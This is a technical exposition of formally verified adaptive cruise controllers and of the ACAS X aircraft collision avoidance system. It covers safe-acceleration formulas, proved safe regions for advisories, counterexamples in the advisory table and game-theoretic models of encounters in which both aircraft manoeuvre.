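This is consistent with a theorem of Strauss and Mitsch, who prove in KeYmaera X that the RSS distance is the smallest safe one. From any shorter gap, some run ends in a collision. (The theorem uses a diamond formula, unusually, to show that a crash is possible.) That run begins with the follower accelerating at its maximum, so the distance is minimal for a controller that may choose any acceleration. A controller that takes account of the acceleration it is about to choose can safely drive closer.

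### The greatest safe acceleration

Loos, Witmer and colleagues built such a controller in *Efficiency Analysis of Formally Verified Adaptive Cruise Controllers* (2013). They considered the open choice in the 2011 model hard to implement and ill suited to studying efficiency, so they replaced it with a function that returns the greatest safe acceleration. Its inputs are the two cars' speeds, the gap D between them, and T, the longest time the follower may have to wait for new information about the leader. Both cars can brake at up to B, whereas the 2011 model allowed the follower weaker brakes.

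In the worst case the leader is already braking at B. The follower accelerates at a for the whole of T and then brakes at B as well. Write u = v_f + aT for its speed at the end of that time. It has then covered (v_f + u)T/2 and needs another u²/(2B) to stop. The greatest safe acceleration is the one that puts both stopping points in the same place:

(v_f + u)T/2 + u²/(2B) = D + v_l²/(2B)

This is a quadratic equation in u. Taking its larger solution and converting back to an acceleration gives

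a = (√(B²T² − 4Bv_fT + 8BD + 4v_l²) − BT − 2v_f) / (2T)

For two cars at 30 m/s with B = 10 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and T = 0.5 s, the results are:

| Gap | Value of the formula | Acceleration returned |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | −3.2 m/s² | −3.2 m/s² |
| 15 m | 0 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| 20 m | 3.0 m/s² | 2 m/s² |

The engine caps the last value. The formula reaches 2 m/s² at 18.3 m, the same gap at which the 2011 model, with equal brakes of 10 m/s², starts to permit free driving. At smaller gaps, the 2011 model requires full braking, while the 2013 function reduces the acceleration gradually.

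The formula fails when the acceleration a would stop the follower before the interval T ends, because the car would then have to roll backwards for the rest of the interval. In that case the function returns −v_f²/(2D + v_l²/B), the gentlest constant braking that stops the follower at or behind the point where the leader stops. A car that has already stopped stays where it is unless a is positive.

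Loos and colleagues proved in KeYmaera that the follower never passes the leader under this function. The invariant, v_f² ≤ v_l² + 2BD, is the 2011 "safely behind" condition for equal brakes, with contact allowed. The proof took 334 user interactions and has 661 nodes, and KeYmaera checks it in 24.2 seconds on a laptop. The function's safety does not follow from the 2011 theorem by refinement, because at 16 m the function returns a small positive acceleration that the older model forbids.

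They showed on paper that no larger value is safe. The function returns the acceleration at which both cars would stop at the same point, so any extra acceleration would make the follower stop farther ahead. Suppose the gap is 15 m and the follower accelerates at 1 m/s² where the function returns zero. In half a second it covers 15.1 m and reaches 30.5 m/s. It then needs 46.5 m to stop, for a total of 61.6 m. The leader, braking from the start, stops 60 m ahead of the follower's initial position. The function therefore returns the largest acceleration that is safe against the worst-case leader in the coming interval, but the argument does not show that it is optimal over the whole journey.

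### How long to wait for a radio message

In the 2013 design, each car broadcasts its position and speed by radio ten times a second, and some messages get lost. If the follower receives nothing for T seconds, the driver has to take over. A longer T means fewer takeovers but more cautious driving, because the function has to allow for a leader that has been braking hard ever since the last message. At 30 m/s and a gap of 50 m, the function returns full acceleration for T = 0.5 s and −3.6 m/s² for T = 3.2 s.

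The signal also weakens as the cars move apart, so messages are less likely to arrive. In the radio model that Loos and colleagues use, the probability that a single message arrives is 96% at 50 m, 42% at 100 m and 4% at 150 m. If the cars stay 150 m apart, the chance that at least one message arrives is 17% within half a second and 69% within 3.2 s.

To compare timeouts, they measure efficiency as

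(a_f + B) / (A + B)

where a_f is the acceleration that the function returns. This is the share of the car's range of accelerations that is safe at that moment, from 0 for full braking to 1 for full acceleration. The three gaps in the table score 0.57, 0.83 and 1. They multiply the score by the probability that a message arrives in time, so a call to the driver counts as zero, the same as full braking. Then they average over gaps of up to 200 m and speeds from 45 to 75 miles per hour, leaving out states in which even full braking might not prevent a collision. Efficiency is low for short timeouts, peaks at 0.709 for T = 3.2 s and falls again after that.

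The 3.2 s figure depends heavily on that average, which gives a gap of 180 m the same weight as one of 30 m. Cars in dense traffic are close enough to receive almost every message, so a shorter timeout would probably suit them better. With T = 3.2 s, a follower at 30 m/s needs a gap of 96 m before it may hold its speed behind a leader at the same speed, and at 96 m fewer than half of the messages arrive.

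Handing over to the driver can also be unsafe, because the function leaves just enough room for full braking at the instant the timeout expires, with no allowance for human reaction time. At 30 m/s, a driver who needs one second to react travels another 30 m before braking.

### Passengers, fuel and the cars behind

The greatest safe acceleration is easy to define and reason about, but it is a poor goal for a car because it includes no target speed. When the leader is far enough ahead, the function returns A, whatever the speed limit is.

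Close behind a leader, the function makes the follower repeat the leader's motion after a delay. Suppose that messages arrive exactly every half second and the follower has settled 15 m behind a leader at 30 m/s, where the function returns zero. The follower then passes every point on the road half a second after the leader. If the leader brakes at 2 m/s² for half a second, its speed falls to 29 m/s and the gap to 14.75 m, and the function returns exactly −2 m/s². The follower repeats the leader's braking even when it was unnecessary, which wastes fuel and makes the ride less comfortable. Every car behind it that uses the same controller does the same, so the disturbance passes down the line without being smoothed out.

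When the leader stops, the follower stops at the same point. Like the 2011 model, the 2013 model treats cars as points. It counts contact as safe, so the theorem holds.

Loos and colleagues note that any acceleration between −B and the function's value is also safe. The function can therefore serve as the upper limit of a control envelope, and something else can choose the acceleration within it. When both cars have equal brakes, this envelope is wider than that of the 2011 model.

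### A controller with a set speed and a headway

In *Stop and Go Adaptive Cruise Control*, Vakili, Singh and colleagues criticise the 2013 controller for having neither a set speed nor a desired following distance. They also call the 3.2 s interval unrealistic for a real-time system, and they expect the car to switch back and forth between the cases of the function, changing its acceleration in ways that would reduce comfort and waste fuel. The objection to switching seems overstated. Under the condition used in the optimality argument, the two braking formulas agree where the controller switches between them, so the switch itself causes no jolt. They also claim that the case for stopping within the interval can never occur, but it does occur for a car moving at 1 m/s, 6 cm behind a stopped leader, with B = 10 m/s² and T = 3.2 s.

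Their own design starts from an abstract model with two modes. If the gap is at or below a safety-critical distance, the car brakes at B. Otherwise it may choose any acceleration from −B to A. KeYmaera proved this model free of collisions. They then split the second mode in two, which gives the practical controller three modes:

- **Cruise** holds the driver's set speed when there is no slower car close enough to matter.
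- **Follow** matches the speed of a slower leader at a chosen headway, the time between the two cars passing the same point.
- **Safety-critical** applies the brakes fully, as in the abstract model.

The first two modes serve the car's purpose. Suppose the car drives at 30 m/s and comes up behind a leader at 20 m/s, with a headway of 1.5 s, A = 2 m/s², B = 10 m/s² and a delay of half a second. For comfort, it should brake at no more than 30% of the maximum, or 3 m/s². It needs 83 m to lose the extra speed at that rate, 25 m to allow for the delay and 30 m for the headway, so it changes from Cruise to Follow at a gap of 139 m. The safety-critical distance is 43 m, and the 2013 function would return full acceleration at any larger gap at these speeds.

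For the three-mode controller, KeYmaera again proved only that the cars don't collide. The evidence that the car keeps to its set speed and headway comes from a simulated test. At first the model required the car to decelerate in Follow whenever it was faster than its leader. An ordinary feedback controller broke this rule in simulation because it contained a term that accumulates past errors, which kept the car accelerating briefly after the leader had slowed down. Vakili and colleagues then changed the model so that Cruise and Follow both start from the full range of accelerations. They proved the three-mode model safe directly and only sketched the argument that it refines the abstract one.

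In one scenario the controller stays safe but behaves badly. A car in Cruise is approaching a slower leader, and the driver lowers the set speed below the leader's speed. The controller then does not change to Follow, because the leader is now faster than the set speed. The car slows down too gently, so it enters the safety-critical zone and brakes fully. Vakili and colleagues derive a lower limit on the new set speed that would prevent this, but leave building it into the controller to future work.

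### Choosing among proved manoeuvres

*Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks* (Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) leaves pursuit of the goal to a separate primary controller, which may be a human operator, an optimised table or a learned policy. The safety controller holds a finite library of action plans. Each plan is a sequence of manoeuvres, the last of which can continue for ever. Each plan also has a condition under which it is proved to stay safe for unlimited time.

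At every decision, the safety controller checks whether some plan in its library would still be safe whatever the primary controller did for one more interval. If so, it does not interfere. Otherwise, it begins a plan that is safe now. It therefore intervenes only at the last moment when a safe plan is still available. The primary controller resumes control once the situation allows.

When two plans begin with the same manoeuvre, the system can switch between them without penalty during that manoeuvre if safety priorities change. Each plan also has a score for how close it comes to the required safety. If unexpected events leave no plan that meets the requirement, the controller takes the one with the best guaranteed score.

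They tried this on a 2016 version of the collision avoidance system ACAS X, which gives pilots instructions about vertical speed, called advisories. The library holds seven plans of one or two advisories each. One tells the pilot to descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more and then at 2,500 or more. The plans allow for a pilot who takes up to five seconds to respond. The requirement is to avoid a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. If no plan can guarantee that, the controller picks the one with the largest worst-case vertical separation.

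The hardest test used encounters built from situations in which ACAS X gave advice that could lead a pilot who followed it into a collision, even though safe advice existed. When sensor noise stayed within the assumptions of the proofs, the safety controller prevented every near mid-air collision. With more noise than the proofs allow for, near mid-air collisions occurred in about 90% of these encounters with ACAS X alone and about 45% with the safety controller added. The safety controller alone did better still.

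Such encounters are rare in normal traffic. In 500,000 simulated encounters modelled on ordinary flights in US airspace, the safety controller reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision by 3.6%, from 1.69 to 1.63 in 10,000. The reported standard deviations are about 0.02 in 10,000, so part of this improvement could be chance.

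## Aircraft collision avoidance: checking the ACAS X advisory table against proved safe regions

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) already had an optimised rule for choosing ACAS X advisories when researchers derived a control envelope to check the rule against. In the cruise control work, by contrast, researchers proved an envelope first and then looked for a way to choose within it.

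The FAA has funded research on ACAS X since 2008, according to the aviation safety reference SKYbrary's *ACAS X* (2025). ACAS X is meant eventually to replace TCAS II, the system that large passenger aircraft carry today. Both systems track nearby aircraft and issue an advisory when one becomes a threat. Neither system advises turns. The aircraft carrying the system is called the ownship, and the other aircraft is called the intruder. The limits that define a near mid-air collision (NMAC), 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, form a collision zone around the ownship shaped like a hockey puck.

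### A table of scores

With one intruder, ACAS X can issue any of 16 advisories, each of which sets a limit on vertical speed. "Do not climb" means a vertical speed of at most zero, "climb at 1,500" means at least 1,500 feet per minute upwards, and the strongest advisories require a climb or descent of at least 2,500 feet per minute. The system can also issue no advisory, which its designers call "clear of conflict".

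TCAS II chooses its advisories by rules that engineers wrote. The designers of ACAS X instead described encounters as a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities. They gave a near mid-air collision a large negative score and every advisory a small negative score, because pilots will not accept a system that keeps interrupting them. A computer then calculated the expected total score of each advisory in each state. In flight, ACAS X looks up the current state and picks the advisory with the highest score. For example, if a near collision scored −10,000 and an advisory scored −1, an alert would be worthwhile only if it lowered the probability of a near collision by more than 1 in 10,000.

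The table's design therefore allows some risk. No table could remove all of it, because two aircraft meeting head-on at the same height may already be too close for any manoeuvre to prevent a collision.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, examined a development version called run 13. Its table distinguishes states by seven quantities:

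| Quantity | Number of values |
|---|---|
| horizontal distance | 101 |
| relative horizontal speed | 187 |
| angle of the relative motion | 37 |
| intruder's height relative to the ownship | 45 |
| ownship's vertical speed | 25 |
| intruder's vertical speed | 25 |
| previous advisory, and whether the pilot is following it | 33 |

Multiplying these gives 648,591,384,375 grid points, and ACAS X interpolates the scores between them. A theorem prover cannot work through a controller with so many separate cases.

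In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues derive a safe region for each advisory, a set of states from which following that advisory prevents every near mid-air collision. They prove the regions correct and then check whether the ACAS X advisory table issues each advisory only inside its region. Because the proof does not depend on the table, the regions can also be used to check later versions of ACAS X or a different system.

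### The safe region of a climb advisory

In this example, the ownship is descending at 20 ft/s (1,200 feet per minute) when ACAS X issues an advisory to climb at 25 ft/s (1,500 feet per minute). In the model, the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more, about 8 ft/s². For now, the example has no pilot delay. The intruder flies level and head-on, and the two aircraft close at 500 ft/s.

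The slowest response that still complies is to accelerate at exactly 8 ft/s² until the climb reaches 25 ft/s, and then to hold that speed. Jeannin and colleagues call this path the nominal trajectory. Write v for the ownship's initial vertical speed, a_lo for the least acceleration and v_lo for the advised speed. After t seconds, the ownship's height relative to its starting point is

vt + a_lo·t²/2, as long as t < (v_lo − v)/a_lo

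v_lo·t − (v_lo − v)²/(2a_lo), from then on

The upper formula describes a parabola and the lower one a straight line. In the example, v is −20, so the ownship sinks another 25 ft in the first 2.5 seconds. It returns to its starting height after 5 seconds and reaches the advised climb rate after 5.6 seconds.

Every pilot who complies flies on this path or above it. The collision zone moves along the path with the aircraft. If the intruder is below the zone whenever it is within 500 ft horizontally, it is also below the zone of any pilot who climbs faster. The safe region consists of the intruder positions that stay beside or below the moving zone for the whole encounter. No region above the path is safe, because the advisory sets no upper limit on the climb.

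| Distance of the intruder | Time until it is within 500 ft | Lowest height of the ownship from then until it has passed | Intruder must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 ft | 2 s | −25 ft | −125 ft |
| 3,000 ft | 5 s | 0 ft | −100 ft |
| 6,000 ft | 11 s | 148 ft | 48 ft |
| 10,000 ft | 19 s | 348 ft | 248 ft |

All heights are relative to the ownship's starting point. When the intruder is 6,000 ft away, the advisory is safe even if the intruder is slightly higher than the ownship, because the ownship has time to climb over it. At 3,000 ft away, the intruder must already be at least 100 ft lower than the ownship for the advisory to be safe. If the intruder climbs or descends at a constant rate, the same calculation applies, using relative vertical speeds.

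### The hybrid program

In the model, ACAS X can change its advice during the encounter, and the pilot can comply in any way. In the program below, r is the horizontal distance, r_v the closing speed and h the intruder's height relative to the ownship. The variable w is 1 for an advisory that sets a minimum vertical speed and −1 for one that sets a maximum. L is the condition that the intruder is in the safe region of the advisory given by w and v_lo.

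```
advise  ≡  ?true  ∪  ((w := −1 ∪ w := 1); v_lo := *; ?L)
pilot   ≡  a := *
motion  ≡  {r′ = −r_v, h′ = −v, v′ = a
            &  w·v ≥ w·v_lo ∨ w·a ≥ a_lo}
```

With r_p for 500 ft and h_p for 100 ft, the theorem is

`Init ∧ L → [(advise; pilot; motion)*] (|r| > r_p ∨ |h| > h_p)`

In each cycle, the system either keeps its current advisory or picks any new one that passes the test L. Keeping the advisory requires only the test `?true`, which always succeeds, so the system can never get stuck. The pilot picks any acceleration, but time passes only while the aircraft has reached the advised speed or is accelerating towards it at a_lo or more. No time passes in the model if the pilot ignores the advisory, so the theorem does not cover that case.

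KeYmaera proved the theorem with L as the loop invariant. L can serve as an invariant, unlike the cruise control's condition for accelerating, because it covers the whole future of an advisory and a pilot who complies cannot leave the region L defines.

### Two formulas for one region

The definition of the region translates directly into logic. For a climb advisory, L is

`∀t ∀r_n ∀h_n ( (r_n, h_n) is the ownship's position at time t on the nominal trajectory → |r − r_n| > r_p ∨ h − h_n < −h_p )`

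This is the implicit form. It follows the geometry closely, which helps in the proof. But it refers to every future instant, so evaluating it for billions of states would take far too long.

The explicit form contains no quantifiers. Its authors traced the edge of the region by hand and noted which corner or side of the collision zone draws each piece. Let τ = (r − r_p)/r_v be the time until the intruder comes within 500 ft. If the ownship has already reached its advised climb by then, the condition is

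h < v_lo·τ − (v_lo − v)²/(2a_lo) − h_p

For the intruder at 6,000 ft, this gives 275 − 127 − 100 = 48 ft, the value in the table. Similar formulas cover the parabola, its lowest point and the advisories that set a maximum. Checking a state now takes only a few arithmetic operations.

KeYmaera also proved that the two forms are equivalent. In principle, an algorithm could derive the explicit form from the implicit one, but Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, wrote that the algorithms available then could not do this in a reasonable time. They had first tried to prove safety directly with the explicit form and found it significantly harder.

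Even with the equivalence proved, transferring the safety theorem between the two forms was laborious. The forms agree only under conditions such as a positive a_lo and w = ±1, but the usual rule for replacing a formula inside a program requires equivalence without conditions. The researchers therefore had to transfer the proof by hand, with more than 200 tactics (commands that direct the prover). In 2026 Prebet and Platzer repeated the transfer with refinement. They replaced only the test `?L` and proved that the required conditions still hold every time the program reaches it, which was easy because the conditions concern constants and the value of w. The new proof needs 16 tactics and covers the basic model, in which the pilot responds at once.

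### Delay, silence and sideways distance

The design work for ACAS X allows pilots up to five seconds to respond to a first advisory and three to respond to one that strengthens it. In the model with delay, the ownship may accelerate up or down within a fixed limit until the pilot responds. The worst case for a climb advisory is a pilot who first pushes the aircraft into a steeper descent. The nominal trajectory then begins with a downward parabola, and the climb starts from a lower height with a lower vertical velocity.

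Suppose the pilot in the example takes three seconds to respond and may accelerate downwards at a third of gravity during that time. The intruder at 6,000 ft must then be at least 368 ft below the ownship's starting height, instead of at most 48 ft above it. If the pilot only continued the descent for those three seconds, 87 ft below would be enough. Most of the added margin therefore comes from allowing for the downward acceleration, which is unlikely.

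"Clear of conflict", which means that ACAS X issues no advisory, also needs a safety condition, because the pilot may then fly freely. ACAS X can issue an advisory every second, so "clear of conflict" counts as safe if some advisory would still be safe after one more second of free flight plus the pilot's delay.

The analysis so far assumes that the two aircraft fly head-on, in a single vertical plane. The general case reduces to this one if neither aircraft turns or changes its horizontal speed. The intruder then follows a straight line relative to the ownship, and its sideways distance n at the closest point is fixed. If n is more than 500 ft, no near collision can happen. Otherwise the encounter is equivalent to a head-on one with a smaller zone, of radius √(500² − n²). For example, an intruder passing 300 ft to the side is within 500 ft only while it is less than 400 ft along the line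 from the closest point. KeYmaera proved this reduction too.

### Checking 648 billion grid points

The first comparison used a July 2014 table and covered 4,461,600 head-on states in which ACAS X had not yet issued an advisory. The table's advice failed the safety condition in 44,306 of them. No advisory could have met the condition in 11,524 of these states, but another advisory would have been safe in the other 32,782.

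The later comparison covered every grid point of run 13. Jeannin and colleagues call a state a counterexample if the table's advisory fails the condition but another available advisory meets it.

| Pilot's response | Grid points that are safe or have no safe alternative | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| after 3 s | 633.4 billion (97.7%) | 15.2 billion (2.3%) |
| at once | 633.0 billion (97.6%) | 15.6 billion (2.4%) |

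The 97.7% includes states in which every advisory fails, so it is not the share of safe advice. The 2.3% is also not the probability that a real encounter gets bad advice, because the designers placed grid points closer together where danger is greatest and included many states that aircraft rarely enter, such as a climb at 10,000 feet per minute. The points are 50 ft apart for relative heights up to 400 ft and as much as 4,000 ft apart farther out.

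### A do-not-climb advisory that causes a near collision

In one counterexample, the intruder is 4,000 ft away and 1,200 ft above the ownship, and the aircraft are closing at 180 ft/s. The ownship is climbing at 50 ft/s (3,000 ft/min), and the intruder is descending at the same rate.

If neither pilot does anything, the two aircraft are at the same height after 12 seconds, but still more than 1,800 ft apart horizontally. When they pass each other, after about 22 seconds, the ownship is more than 1,000 ft higher.

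The table's advice is "do not climb". A pilot who responds at once with a downward acceleration of a quarter of gravity levels off after about six seconds, 156 ft above the starting height. The intruder keeps descending and is 67 ft below the ownship when the aircraft pass, which is a near mid-air collision. An instruction to maintain the climb would have satisfied the safety condition.

When Jeannin and colleagues inspected the table with its developers, they found that inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing were a major cause. Such an error would explain the advice, because if the aircraft did meet after 12 seconds, levelling off would leave them about 440 ft apart, whereas continuing to climb would bring them together. The developers began improving the timing estimates as a result. They had also independently found a closely related do-not-climb case through simulation and were correcting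 it in the next revision. Simulation can therefore find this kind of fault too, but the formal comparison found it without anyone having to guess which encounters to simulate.

### Why a counterexample may be harmless

The safety condition requires an advisory to be safe even if the pilot follows it forever. But while the aircraft are still far apart, ACAS X often deliberately issues a mild advisory or none, then strengthens or reverses its advice if the danger grows. When the researchers ran encounters based on their counterexamples through the full system, it resolved many of them this way.

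Other counterexamples come from the worst-case assumptions. In one, the ownship is flying level and ACAS X issues no advisory. The intruder is 1,000 ft above, 150 ft away horizontally and descending at 3,000 ft/min. Under the analysis, the ownship may climb for one second and then descend at only 1,500 ft/min. More than half a minute after the start, the intruder touches the far edge of the collision zone, at a vertical separation of 99.84 ft. An advisory to descend faster, issued at any point in the first 20 seconds, would have prevented this.

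The theorem proves that advice inside the region is safe, but its conditions are sufficient, not necessary, so advice outside the region may also be safe. The comparison also assumes that the intruder keeps its vertical speed, while the Markov decision process takes into account that an aircraft climbing or descending steeply may well level off.

### Safeable advisories

The developers considered many of the counterexamples false alarms, so in 2016 Jeannin and colleagues introduced a weaker condition called safeability. An advisory is safeable if it is safe or if later advisories can still make it safe.

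The do-not-climb advisory above shows the difference. Suppose the pilot levels off and holds that height. If ACAS X advises a climb at 1,500 feet per minute within about six seconds of the first advisory, even a pilot who needs five seconds to respond gets more than 100 feet above the intruder in time. The first advisory is unsafe if nothing follows it, but the system can still correct it during those six seconds.

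Calculating the safeable region requires the fastest permitted response as well as the slowest, because a correction may reverse the direction when the pilot has already climbed too far. The model therefore adds upper limits on acceleration and vertical speed, typically half of gravity and 10,000 feet per minute. For a climb advisory, the slowest and fastest responses give a lowest and a highest path up to the time ε at which the correction takes effect. The calculation then extends the lowest path with the strongest climb advisory and the highest path with the strongest descend advisory. The original advisory is safeable if the intruder stays clear below the lower extended path or clear above the upper one.

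KeYmaera X proved that no near collision occurs as long as every advisory is safeable when ACAS X issues it. The researchers designed this condition so that a suitable next advisory should always exist when ε runs out, but they did not prove that it does. The model requires a new advisory at that moment, and every option includes a test. If no advisory passed, the run would end, and the failure would not make a box formula false.

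The new comparison combined four pairs of delays with four limits on how hard the pilot may accelerate before responding. Checks on this scale took about eight days on a cluster with 480 processor cores. The table counts safeable counterexamples in millions. Each column shows when the pilot starts to follow the original advisory and when the correction takes effect.

| Free acceleration | 0 s and 1 s | 1 s and 2 s | 3 s and 5 s | 5 s and 7 s |
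|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost none | 266.3 | 99.7 | 39.2 | 31.6 |
| g/6 | 310.0 | 117.2 | 101.4 | 164.9 |
| g/3 | 353.2 | 138.6 | 277.7 | 544.7 |
| g/2 | 398.9 | 163.6 | 668.8 | 898.7 |

With the original condition, the same 16 settings gave between 14.8 and 15.5 billion counterexamples. That check covered only the roughly 196 billion states in which ACAS X had not previously issued an advisory, so the true reduction is at least as large as the totals suggest. Counterexamples made up nearly 8% of those states, while counterexamples to the safeable condition make up between 0.005% and 0.14% of the whole grid.

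A lower count of counterexamples does not always mean a safer table. In the top row, the count falls as the pilot's delay grows, although slower pilots cannot make an encounter safer. It falls because a state counts as a counterexample only if some other advisory would have worked, and longer delays leave more states in which none would. Across the whole comparison, there are 11.0 to 14.2 billion of these unresolvable states, far more than the counterexamples. The published theorem on safeable advisories assumes that the pilot responds at once, so the KeYmaera X proof does not cover the delays in this comparison.

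The remaining counterexamples deserve more attention because a correction may come too late. In one, the ownship is descending at 2,000 ft/min and the intruder, 300 ft higher, is descending at 3,000 ft/min. They are 1,500 ft apart and closing slowly, at 90 ft/s. The table's advice is to maintain the descent. The strongest correction in that direction is a descent at 2,500 ft/min, which is still slower than the intruder's, so the intruder keeps gaining on the ownship from above. The aircraft stay within horizontal conflict range for seven seconds, long enough for the intruder to enter the zone. A reversal at the seventh second also fails. If ACAS X had first advised the pilot not to descend, the intruder could have passed below. The researchers turned such states into short test encounters and gave them to the developers.

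### What the comparison leaves out

The proofs assume that neither aircraft turns and that the intruder never changes its vertical speed. Jeannin and colleagues defend this by arguing that most aircraft fly straight most of the time, so ACAS X should at least handle such encounters. But the intruder in the model cannot react, so the proofs do not cover an intruder with its own collision avoidance system. When both pilots manoeuvre, the analysis has to treat the encounter as a game. The proofs also exclude encounters with several intruders and the special advisory that ACAS X has for them.

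The comparison also assumes exact positions and speeds, whereas sensors in flight provide only estimates. It examines only the stored table, but the full system adjusts the scores as it runs, for example to avoid sending an aircraft towards the ground or to coordinate its advice with the other aircraft.

Checking only the grid points leaves the states between them largely unchecked, because interpolation can select an advisory that is best at none of the surrounding points. Suppose "climb" scores 10 and "descend" scores 0 at one grid point, the scores are reversed at its neighbour, and "level off" scores 6 at both. Halfway between them, "climb" and "descend" each score 5, so interpolation selects "level off", which a check of the two grid points would not have tested. The safe regions cover all states, including those off the grid, so the missing step is a method for working out which advisories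 can be selected inside each cell. Jeannin and colleagues planned to use optimisation to show that no unsafe advisory can be selected there, and to divide or sample the cells for which this fails. Until someone completes that step, the comparison is a very thorough test of ACAS X but does not verify it.

### Building the regions into the system

The safe regions ignore how much an advisory disturbs the pilot, while the table weighs disturbance against safety. In 2015 Jeannin and colleagues were discussing three ways to combine them with the developers:

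- The optimisation could give a prohibitive score to any advisory outside its safe region. The table would then take the regions into account from the beginning, but somebody has to decide how large the penalty should be.
- A separate component could check the table's final choice in flight and replace it if it falls outside the region. This gives the strongest guarantee whenever the assumptions of the model hold, at the price of an additional component.
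- The regions could become one more of the adjustments that ACAS X makes to its scores in flight. This fits easily into the existing design, but the new adjustment might conflict with the others, and its size is again an open question.

Only the separate check makes the proof apply to every advisory that reaches the pilot, because other scores can outweigh a penalty unless it is large enough to act as a ban. However, the check must handle states in which no advisory is provably safe, and run 13 has billions of them. The safeable regions would suit the check better than the original regions, which would make it interrupt pilots more often by rejecting the mild early advisories that ACAS X issues on purpose.

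This work led to the safety controller with a library of proved manoeuvres, which researchers tested on ACAS X in 2019. In *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues (2021) describe that development and report using safeable states to reduce the number of inputs they had to check in a neural network for collision avoidance.

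### ACAS X in 2026

The FAA's technical standard for ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, took effect in February 2020. It classes a wrong or missing advisory as a hazardous failure, one severity level above a false alarm. Maggard (2023) reported in *Collision Avoidance Systems*, a September presentation for the FAA, that the agency had received no applications under the standard and granted no certifications. By then the FAA had stopped accepting new applications under the TCAS II standard. US operating rules allowed either system, while Europe still required TCAS II and was working on a change.

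The FAA followed with guidance for operators in November, *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024), which covers both systems. The agency published *Airworthiness Approval of Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems (ACAS)* (2024) a month later, and its records now list that document as inactive.

As of March 2026, ACAS Xa equipment had not yet been certified. The House Transportation Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7613* (2026) is a proposed law that responds to the January 2025 collision near Washington's Reagan airport, which killed 67 people. It would set up a committee to consider, among other things, how long certification is likely to take. It would require selected new and existing aircraft to carry ACAS Xa by the end of 2031, with a possible two-year extension. It would also have the FAA study whether the system should give advisories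 at lower altitudes than it does now.

Daleo reported in *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation* (7 December 2026) that Congress had agreed on a consolidated bill. The bill would require aircraft that must broadcast their position to also carry receivers for other aircraft's broadcasts. ACAS Xa uses these broadcasts as one of its inputs, but a receiver alone does not give climb or descend advisories.

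According to a 2026 commentary from the International Federation of Airworthiness, ACAS X has been operating on commercial aircraft for years. This conflicts with the FAA's 2023 account and with the House text. The discrepancy may come from confusing the FAA's 2020 approval of the technical standard with approval of equipment built to it.

Other versions are in development for small and large unmanned aircraft and for helicopters. Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, reports that FAA standards in force since February 2026 include a class of radar meant to support ACAS Xu, the version for larger unmanned aircraft.

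## Two aircraft that both manoeuvre: collision avoidance as a game

On 1 July 2002 a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev Tu-154 collided near Überlingen. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau BFU, lists 71 deaths. TCAS had told the 757 to descend and the Tupolev to climb. The 757's crew obeyed, but the Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend on an air traffic controller's instructions. The aviation journalist Learmount recounts from the flight recorders that they kept descending despite the order to climb and a later one to increase the climb. The aircraft met at 34,890 feet. Both crews were trying to avoid a collision. If either aircraft had stayed at 36,000 feet, the other's descent would have put more than 1,000 feet between them.

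The proofs of the safe regions for ACAS X advisories assume that the intruder keeps its vertical speed, so they do not cover encounters in which both aircraft manoeuvre. A model of these encounters must also record which pilot makes each choice.

### Choices that belong to someone

A box formula of dL requires every choice to be safe, which is too strong when two pilots manoeuvre. The ownship's pilot needs only one response that is safe whatever the intruder does.

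*Differential Game Logic* (Platzer, 2014) extends dL to such situations with one new operator, the dual. The dual of a program α, written αᵈ, is the same program with the two players' roles exchanged. Platzer calls the players Angel and Demon. In a box formula, Demon tries to achieve the stated goal. Because that name is confusing for a pilot trying to avoid a collision, this section calls Demon the ownship and Angel the opponent.

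The formula [α]P now means that the ownship has a winning strategy: a way of making the choices marked with ᵈ so that P holds at the end, whatever the opponent does with the others. If nothing carries the mark, the opponent makes every choice and the formula has its old meaning. The dL rule for a choice joins the two options with "and". Under ᵈ, the "and" becomes an "or":

`[(α ∪ β)ᵈ]P ↔ [αᵈ]P ∨ [βᵈ]P`

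When the opponent chooses between two options, both must be safe, but when the ownship chooses, only one has to be. Likewise, when the opponent assigns an arbitrary value to a variable, the outcome must be safe for all values, but when the ownship does so, it only has to be safe for some value.

If we delete the coasting condition from the model of the car at the stop line, the car may brake or coast at any time. The dL formula is then false, because in some runs the car coasts over the line. Putting the choice between braking and coasting under ᵈ makes the formula true again, because the controller can always brake. A dL proof gives a control envelope, while the game proof shows only that a controller with the right strategy stays safe.

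A player who fails a test now also loses at once. For the opponent, this has the same effect as the old rule, which discarded failed runs, but the ownship cannot escape a danger by reaching one of its own tests that it cannot pass.

The order of moves matters as well. In one of Platzer's examples, a robot has to stay close to another robot that always picks its acceleration first, and the robot that picks second wins by copying that acceleration. A pilot who has to commit before knowing what the other pilot will do needs a manoeuvre that works against every possible reply.

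Platzer proves that from every state exactly one of the two players has a winning strategy, provided their goals are opposites. If the ownship doesn't have one, the opponent can force a near collision in the model.

### Who decides what in the ACAS X games

Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022), in *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, built seven such games and proved a theorem about each in KeYmaera X. The simplest one with a manoeuvring intruder looks like this:

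```
advise    ≡  ?true  ∪  ((w := −1 ∪ w := 1); v_lo := *; ?L)
ownship   ≡  (a_o := *; ?(−a_max ≤ a_o ≤ a_max))ᵈ
intruder  ≡  a_i := *; ?(−c < a_i < c)
motion    ≡  {r′ = −r_v, h′ = −v, v′ = a_o − a_i}
```

`Init ∧ L → [(advise; ownship; (intruder; motion)*)*] (|r| > r_p ∨ |h| > h_p)`

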